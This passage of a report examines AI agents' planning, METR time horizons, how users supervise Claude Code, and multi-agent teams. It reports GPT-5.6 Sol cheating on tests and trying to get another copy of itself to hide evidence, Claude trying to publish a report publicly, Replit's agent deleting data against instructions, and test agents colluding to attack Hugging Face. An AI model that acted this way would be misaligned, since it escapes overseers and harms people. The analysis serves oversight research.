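The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it had very little evidence of where the curve should cross 50%. METR called none of the three figures robust. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the two larger figures and much of the interval around the smallest are above that limit.

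Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The figure that counts cheating as failure is the most useful for deciding what to delegate, because a program that only passes its tests by reading them is worthless to a customer. It may underestimate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if the shortcut had been closed. METR adds that the wording of its prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

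METR relied on other evidence to judge how dangerous the model was. Based on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, METR believed that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

METR has not published a newer horizon. When Metavert read METR's data file on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May, before the Sol report. The one later estimate, for OpenAI's September 2026 model GPT-6 Astra, comes from other researchers and measures a different horizon, in which the model is not allowed to write out any reasoning.

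### A measure of more than planning

To finish an 11-hour programming task, an agent has to plan, but it also has to read unfamiliar code, use its tools correctly, notice its mistakes and remember what it tried earlier. A model that became better at any of these would get a longer time horizon even if its plans stayed the same. When METR's researchers compared failed attempts by older and newer models for their 2025 paper, they found that the newer models were better at using tools, at reasoning and coding, and at adapting to mistakes rather than repeating them as older models had. They also found that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information. Planning is harder in those conditions, which METR's tasks mostly lack because a program has to be able to score the result.

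Corrêa and colleagues' test comes closer to isolating planning, since the model has to produce the whole plan without tools or feedback. The test also gives the model every rule it needs, whereas office work never comes with a complete set of rules. Neither kind of score can replace the other. A model could compete with the best planning programs and still be unreliable on a two-hour job, or it could finish the job by trying things until the tests passed rather than by planning.

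Sol's cheating makes the time horizon even harder to interpret, because METR's standard method counts cheating as failure even when it takes planning. For example, an agent has to plan several steps to hide code in an intermediate submission, read what the code reveals about the tests, and then write a program that passes them.

### Approving the plan and missing the steps

A written plan gives a supervisor something to approve before the agent acts, but to approve it properly she has to find its mistakes. Kambhampati and colleagues warned that a model's plan can look reasonable to a lay reader and still fail when someone carries it out. The travel plans in *DeepPlanning* support this warning. Most of them passed most of the checks, so a supervisor would have had to look up opening hours and available seats to find the fault, which is work she had hoped to delegate.

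The employee's approval also covers only the plan she read. When a step fails, a capable agent changes the plan, and an employee who approved "find a free room on Thursday" has not approved moving somebody else's meeting. A harness that checks tool calls against a plan, as PlanGuard's does, could prompt her for approval again when they differ. This would restore her control but interrupt her, most often on open-ended tasks, which are the tasks developers chose planning for.

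A ReAct agent may have no complete plan for a supervisor to approve. Yao and colleagues argued that people can follow its thoughts instead, and they showed a person correcting an agent by editing one of its thoughts during a run. This works only if someone is reading at that moment and the thoughts contain the plan. *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* gives outlining an essay as an example of planning, and an outline is easy to read. But models can also do a lot without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes its result as in line with a UK government estimate of 30 minutes on maths problems. The same researchers had earlier predicted that the no-CoT horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. So a task that takes a person half an hour may leave no written reasoning for a supervisor to check, although any tool calls will still appear in the transcript.

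Someone who saw only the task and the passing score would have missed Sol's cheating attempts. METR found them because it routinely looks for cheating and has several people review the flagged runs. One evaluation has about 1,000 runs and takes at least a week or two. Few customers could check an agent's daily work that way, and longer tasks have more steps to read.

The model also concealed some of its misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, it tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents and that OpenAI avoids training the model on its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A test before release couldn't determine whether it had, because that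 would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

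## Human supervision in practice: how people approve and interrupt Claude Code

METR has several people check suspicious runs, but when an agent does ordinary work, usually only the person who gave it the task checks what it does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how users supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, and the user could interrupt it at any moment.

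### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic used data from Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. It could examine these API calls only individually, because it has no reliable way to link them into sessions.

Claude Code can log turn lengths, approvals and interruptions directly. Claude judged other measures from the data, such as how complex a task was or whether a person was involved. Anthropic's staff could not read the transcripts for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could. They found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the involvement figures are upper limits.

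A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic focused more on the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. This length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled and people came back from their holidays.

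The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were also growing more trusting or more ambitious, and that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, but acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because METR's figure measures how long the tasks take humans.

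### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people who approve less are still supervising, but have moved their attention to where it is more useful.

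The same figures also fit a less reassuring account, in which people get tired of the prompts, turn them off, and come back when the result looks wrong. People's reasons for interrupting don't show which account is right. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. A correction may well stop something harmful, but no reason on Anthropic's list is specifically about preventing damage. The interruption rate is therefore better evidence that people steer the work than that they guard against accidents.

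Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The most experienced are unusually heavy users. The curves cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way had presumably stopped well before reaching that many.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic treats such questions as a form of oversight, but cautions that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments.

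On the public API, human involvement fell as tasks got harder. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The drop may have little to do with trust, because approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. Even so, people look least closely at tasks where mistakes are hardest to foresee.

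Usage logs aren't enough to determine which of the two readings is right. A log shows that a user approved a command, but not whether she read it. If she didn't interrupt a long turn, she may have followed it closely and been satisfied, or she may have been away. Logs also don't show how many harmful actions occurred, so we can't calculate what share users caught. Researchers could test the two readings by planting a harmful action in a run that nobody approves step by step, and recording whether the user notices and how long she takes.

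Anthropic is also studying its own product. It collected the data, chose the measures and used its own model for much of the classification, and outsiders can't examine the transcripts. It recommends that policymakers not require people to approve every action, which suits its commercial interests because it sells agents. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and the arithmetic supports it.

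### The arithmetic of attention

Take an invented but plausible case in which an agent makes 300 tool calls an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one. The review takes

300 × 20 s = 6,000 s = 100 minutes

of attention for every hour the agent works. One person who never paused could keep up with 180 calls. Someone who can spare 15 minutes an hour has three seconds for each call, or can read 45 of them properly and wave the other 255 through. A second agent running in parallel doubles the load.

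The reviewer can slow the agent down, skim, or approve whole classes of action in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) suggests that many users skim or approve in advance. Users accepted 97% of permission prompts, but this proves little by itself because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. Users' settings are stronger evidence. In June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

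Users do push back on bigger questions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some rejections must have reflected taste, but a plan at least gives users something to form an opinion about.

### What the approvals were worth

Anthropic also tested manual approval in an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the experiment replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

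The testers worked in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose, so developers at their own jobs might be more careful. But the testers' refusal rate was already low near the start of a session, at 17%, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%) and missed 116, of which testers had caught six. Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 89.6%. At least in a setting like this one, a person who clicks through prompts adds almost no protection beyond the classifier.

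Since 14 August, this classifier has supervised new Claude Code sessions by default on most individual and team plans, in what Anthropic calls auto mode. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default the following week.

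The February figures on approval therefore describe a practice that Anthropic has since stopped encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Users get fewer prompts that they might ignore, but they also have fewer occasions to look at what the agent is doing.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and the rates cover only flagged sessions.

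Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He doubts that any version could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to fetch files with a tool that turns out to be malicious, since each command in such an attack looks like routine work.

More autonomy could also offset some of the gain by increasing the number of risky actions. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, so users would have to run about eight times as many risky commands before auto mode let through more than people did. There is no evidence of an increase that large. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues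 normally review before merging.

### Checking the finished work

Even when nobody checks an agent's individual steps, someone can still review the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers used Claude Code and a competing tool, Cursor, with no limit on spending.

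The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level.

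Total volume rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests with no human review has grown faster than their share, because the total has also grown. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase.

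He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged grew from 9% to 15%. Even a flat rate would show little about the quality of review, because lenient reviewers reading worse code can approve the same share of pull requests as strict reviewers reading good code.

The revert rate is more informative, since a revert undoes a change after somebody has merged it. If careless review had let through many more serious faults, reverts should have become more common, and as a share of all pull requests they declined slightly. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that review still works, for three reasons:

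- Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and people now read less of the code.
- Growing volume dilutes the rate. Revert requests per developer rose about 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the share fell even though the number of reverts went up.
- Developers can repair a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall.

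He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Neither measure would detect working code that people will later be unable to understand.

When people did review AI-written code, they don't seem to have rushed. Those pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other work in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments, after allowing for size. The company kept up mainly by merging more code without human review.

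### What the security agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The first rule in that guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

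Within that limit, the agencies want people involved at several points:

- A person must approve "decision-making steps" in the agent's workflow.
- High-stakes actions need a person's approval as well as agreement among several agents. For moderate stakes, the agents' agreement is enough.
- An agent approved for low-risk work must not move on to riskier activities by itself.
- An agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer.
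- People should be able to watch the agent live, interrupt it, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards.

The first of these is workable only if read narrowly. An agent makes a decision before every tool call, and if each one counts as a decision-making step, the reviewer again needs 100 minutes of attention an hour. The agencies acknowledge that agents can outpace people's ability to monitor them. Later advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), dated 24 July, asks for human approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions", which is easier to apply. But on 11 August, after an incident with an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to broader wording, advising that a person should "review, approve and monitor agent actions".

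Approving only the high-stakes actions would take little time. On the public API, Claude judged 0.8% of actions to be irreversible. If that share held for the hypothetical agent making 300 calls an hour, a person would see two or three requests an hour and could spend five minutes on each. Anthropic similarly still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Time is one obstacle, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved commands that were clearly dangerous. Fewer requests would probably help, since testers refused less often as the prompts piled up, but even early in a session they missed about five in six of the dangerous commands. A request may need to look different from a routine prompt and explain what the action would change and whether anyone could undo it. Software also has to pick out the important actions before they run, so a person's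 approval is only as reliable as that selection. The agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and Anthropic's classifier does a similar job for individual actions.

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise Claude Code by watching it and interrupting, an approach that satisfies another of the agencies' requests. This suits code that a developer can test and restore, but it is a poor safeguard against an action like the Replit deletion, which took seconds according to the agent's account.

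The agencies want uncertain agents to stop and ask, and Claude Code's users already see this more often than anything else the agencies request. It requires no attention from users until the agent has a question. But it depends on the agent recognizing when it needs help, so an agent that confidently misreads its instructions will not ask.

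## Designed teams of agents: Google's comparison of 260 configurations

Under the security agencies' guidance, agreement among several agents is enough to approve an action with moderate stakes. The value of that agreement depends on how the agents communicate and whether they tend to make the same mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on the same tasks. Depending on the task and the arrangement, the teams' success rate ranged from 70.0% below a single agent's to 80.8% above it. The researchers, most of them at Google, first posted the study in December 2025 and have since added two benchmarks, which weakened some of the original findings.

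### Who sends what to whom

The study compares five arrangements:

- **One agent** does the whole task in a single loop of up to ten iterations, with all its earlier steps in its context.
- **Independent agents** work in parallel and never exchange messages. Each of the three sends its result to an aggregator, which joins the results together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **An orchestrator with workers** sends a part of the task to each of three agents. They report back to the orchestrator, never to one another. It checks and combines what they send, and can hand out more work for up to five rounds.
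- **Peers** have no orchestrator. Each of three agents sends its findings to the other two over three rounds of debate, and they settle on an answer together.
- **A hybrid** has an orchestrator that hands out and collects work, but its workers can also send one another a limited number of messages.

A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four benchmarks with nine models and five arrangements make 180 configurations. The two newer benchmarks add 80, because Anthropic had withdrawn one of the models by then. (The results for those two also list Gemini 3 Flash, and the published averages include it, so the real total may be 270.)

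All arrangements had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues also report matching the computing budget, at an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A team therefore has to use some of its tokens for messages between agents, while a lone agent can use all of them on the task.

### Where teams helped and where they hurt

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
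| Finance-Agent (an entry-level analyst's questions) | 34.9% | Orchestrator, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 31.8% | Peers, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (email, calendar and other office tasks) | 62.9% | Peers, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (system administration and similar work) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Orchestrator, −19.2% |
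| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative. On Finance-Agent, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. On PlanCraft, independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

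Transcripts from the two extremes suggest why. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the available materials and a third to craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third worker had anything useful to do. On a financial question, a single agent went through news and company filings in turn and ran out of room to read any of them closely. The orchestrator assigned regulation, filings and business operations to different workers, and none had to wait for another's result.

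### The 45% threshold

Teams gained less where a single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a success rate of about 45%, above which adding agents tends to do more harm than good. They derive it from a regression model that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms determine the effect of adding agents:

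0.040 L − 0.236 P L,

where L is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, P is the success rate of a single agent, and both are on standardised scales. Each increase in L changes predicted success by 0.040 − 0.236 P. This is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The exact figure deserves little weight because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the term that makes the benefit decline loses significance (p = 0.105) once the calculation accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the decline their most robust finding and cite p = 0.004, but that value belongs to a different term, which shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for teams.

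The general tendency has some independent support. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50%. On the two added benchmarks, the 45% rule correctly predicted whether teams would help or hurt in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was GPT-5, which solved 65% of the software tasks alone and 70% in a team of peers. But each score on these two benchmarks is based on only 20 tasks, and the best of four teams will often beat a single agent whose score is low partly by bad luck.

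The full regression fits modestly, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373. It accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler version that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so all the coordination measures together add almost nothing to its predictive power. In January, Kim and Liu (2026) reported an R² of 0.513 with four benchmarks, in a Google post also called *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*.

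The predictive model is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores, and it identifies the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. This ranking ability did not carry over to the three newer models, where it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best for each.

One agent and an orchestrated team succeeded about equally often overall, but the team had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, which seems inconsistent with the matched budgets. If so, extra computing may explain part of the gain on financial questions, and the losses elsewhere are worse than they look.

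### What error amplification means

The study's most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrated team amplifies them 4.4 times. Kim and Liu described these figures as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Readers could easily conclude from this description that a team of independent agents is wrong 17 times as often as one agent.

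That can't be right. Single agents failed on more than a third of the tasks in every benchmark, so even a team that failed every time would have less than three times their failure rate. The current version of the study separates two measures. At the level of whole tasks, error amplification is

A = E_team / E_single,

where E is the share of tasks that fail. On PlanCraft, independent agents failed 83.0% of the time and single agents 43.2%, so A is 1.9. Kim and colleagues give typical values of 1.1 to 1.3.

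The 17.2 and the 4.4 are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the transcripts and with one agent set at 1. Peers score 7.8 and hybrids 5.1. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the orchestrator, which can catch agents' mistakes before they enter the combined result, whereas nobody checks the mistakes of independent agents. But they describe this measure only in words, and by their own count independent agents had no coordination failures, because they never coordinate. The measure also doesn't predict success once the regression accounts for the other measures (p = 0.66).

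The study's count of factual errors is better evidence for checking. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer errors than single agents on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Orchestrators were especially good at noticing omissions, where an agent overlooks something already established. These occurred in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator and 24.1% with independent agents. More communication was not always better, since hybrids misread messages or allocated tasks badly in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for teams with a plain orchestrator.

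### Three agents that each err 10% of the time

Suppose that three agents each do one part of a report, that each makes an error 10% of the time, and that any error spoils the report. If the errors are independent, the share of spoiled reports is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27%.

A single agent doing all three parts with the same reliability would do just as badly. Dividing the work saves time but doesn't make it more accurate, and any mistakes in the handoffs add to the errors.

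*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models an orchestrator as catching a share d of the errors before it combines the parts. If it catches half, each part has a 5% chance of still containing an error, and about 14% of the reports (1 − 0.95³) are wrong.

Now suppose that all three agents answer the same question and the majority decides. The vote goes wrong only if at least two agents do, and in the worst case they give the same wrong answer:

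3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

The same three agents can therefore produce a wrong result 27% or 2.8% of the time, depending on how the harness combines their work.

The low figure depends on independence. Suppose that in a share c of cases all three agents rely on the same outdated web page, or have the same gap in their training, so that they are right or wrong together. The majority is then wrong with probability

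0.1 c + 0.028 (1 − c).

The share of wrong answers is 6.4% when c is one half and 10% when c is 1. At 1, the second and third agents add cost without reducing errors.

Adding more voters doesn't solve this. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N votes with an average correlation ρ carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, three votes are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, and 100 votes are equivalent to just under two.

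Real models do share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer. Part of that shortfall may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Errors probably overlap even more in a team built from one model with several prompts, so agreement among its members is a weak reason to allow an action.

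Debate can also remove useful disagreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned weak evidence into a confident probability because none checked what it had received.

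### Fourteen ways to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the ways teams of agents fail. They built the classification from 150 transcripts with expert annotators, who agreed closely on how to apply it (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then used it to label more than 1,600 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks. Later studies such as *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) and *LumiMAS* (2025) use the same classification.

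| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; approving a wrong result |

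Many of these failures can occur with a single agent. A coding agent can repeat steps or stop too early on its own, and Replit's agent disobeyed its instructions while working alone. Withholding information from another agent or ignoring its input can happen only in a team.

With newer models, approving a wrong result seems to be the mistake most indicative of a failed run. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found it in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 94% and 50%, so a run can still succeed despite this mistake.

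The list also reflects the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each have a private context. It drops failure types that require a shared process, such as a lost conversation history, and adds others, such as a capability that goes undiscovered.

### Anthropic's research system

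Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial team with an orchestrator. A user's question goes through the following steps:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves its plan outside its context, because the harness cuts the context if it exceeds 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each a topic.
3. The subagents search in parallel, each with its own context, and report their findings.
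4. The lead agent decides whether it needs more research and, if so, creates further subagents.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system found the right answers by dividing the companies among its agents, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

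Teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. A team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, and Anthropic attributes most of the team's success to this. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic doesn't say how a single agent would have done with as many tokens as the team, so it's unclear how much of the 90.2% gain came from the division of labour. The gain is also relative, and comes from a private test for which Anthropic gives no scores.

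Anthropic's experience otherwise agrees fairly well with Google's results. The company recommends teams for work that splits into parallel parts and advises against them when agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, as they did in most coding tasks in 2025. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) goes further for agents that talk with a user while they work, placing the burden of proof on anyone proposing a multi-agent design.

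### Supervising a team

An instruction can change each time one agent passes it to another. Suppose the employee asks an orchestrator to arrange Thursday's review without moving anyone else's meeting. If the orchestrator tells the calendar agent only to "free up two o'clock", the calendar agent can move someone's meeting while following its instructions exactly. Vague instructions from Anthropic's lead agent caused this kind of trouble. When it asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

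Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear limits. It also recommends that subagents save their results to files and pass on a reference, because relaying everything through the lead agent loses detail. A harness could similarly preserve the employee's restriction by copying her words into every agent's context. Better still, it could deny the calendar agent permission to move other people's meetings.

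Responsibility is also harder to assign. The orchestrator didn't move any meetings, and the calendar agent that did had never seen the rule against it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people experienced in debugging such systems read complete transcripts of failed runs and named the agent and the step at fault. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A supervisor with less time and experience would probably do worse.

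She may not know there is anything to investigate. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that about 75% of failures in the teams it tested raised no error signal. The run finished normally and produced a plausible answer, and someone had to inspect the answer to see that it was unusable.

Teams also take longer to inspect. In Google's study, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, an orchestrated team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. At 20 seconds a turn, a reviewer would need about two and a half minutes for the single agent and nearly 15 for the hybrid. The reviewer would also have to piece together several transcripts to see what information each agent had when it acted. Those transcripts are complete only if the agents communicate solely through the channels their developer gave them.

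An orchestrator makes some of this easier because all the work passes through it. A harness can hold the plan for approval before any worker starts, or check the results before passing them on. A team of peers has no single point where a harness could do this. Anthropic's lead agent, however, waits for its subagents to finish and can't redirect them in the meantime, so anyone supervising through it has to wait as well.

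The same position makes an orchestrator a single point of failure. If it misreads the request, every worker receives the wrong task. If a worker passes along text that an attacker planted on a web page, the orchestrator may spread the attacker's instructions to the other workers. One slow subagent can also hold up Anthropic's whole system. Kim and colleagues tested the milder problem of a weak orchestrator. With GPT-5 as the workers, replacing a GPT-5 orchestrator with the much smaller GPT-5 nano reduced accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 34% to 21%. With Claude models, a similar replacement reduced it by only one point. In all three model families, weak workers under a strong orchestrator did slightly worse than strong workers under a weak one, so a good orchestrator can't make up for weak workers.

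Some designs avoid the bottleneck. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which up to 128 agents with no assigned jobs publish their findings to a shared store. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents, and adding a broken agent to seven healthy ones left the score at 19.4%. However, the broken agent only received error messages and published nothing. An agent that published convincing falsehoods would be a harder test, and a system without an orchestrator has no obvious place to catch them.

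Testing each agent separately won't show whether a team is safe, because accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026). *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes measuring how each agent responds to wrong input and calculating from this how far an error is likely to spread. The method predicts relative risk, so a developer could use it to decide where to add a check, but would still have to test the whole team. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably alter how its subagents behaved, so a test of the whole team also goes out of date quickly.

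## An undesigned team of agents: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In Google's comparison, developers decided which agents in each team could exchange messages. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found their own way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to work together or to attack a real company.

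In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, which also covers the months before the attack and the company's response. The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for and whether they managed to falsify any records.

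### Tasks without a solution

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, which it submits as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against dangerous cyber activity to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on Sol.

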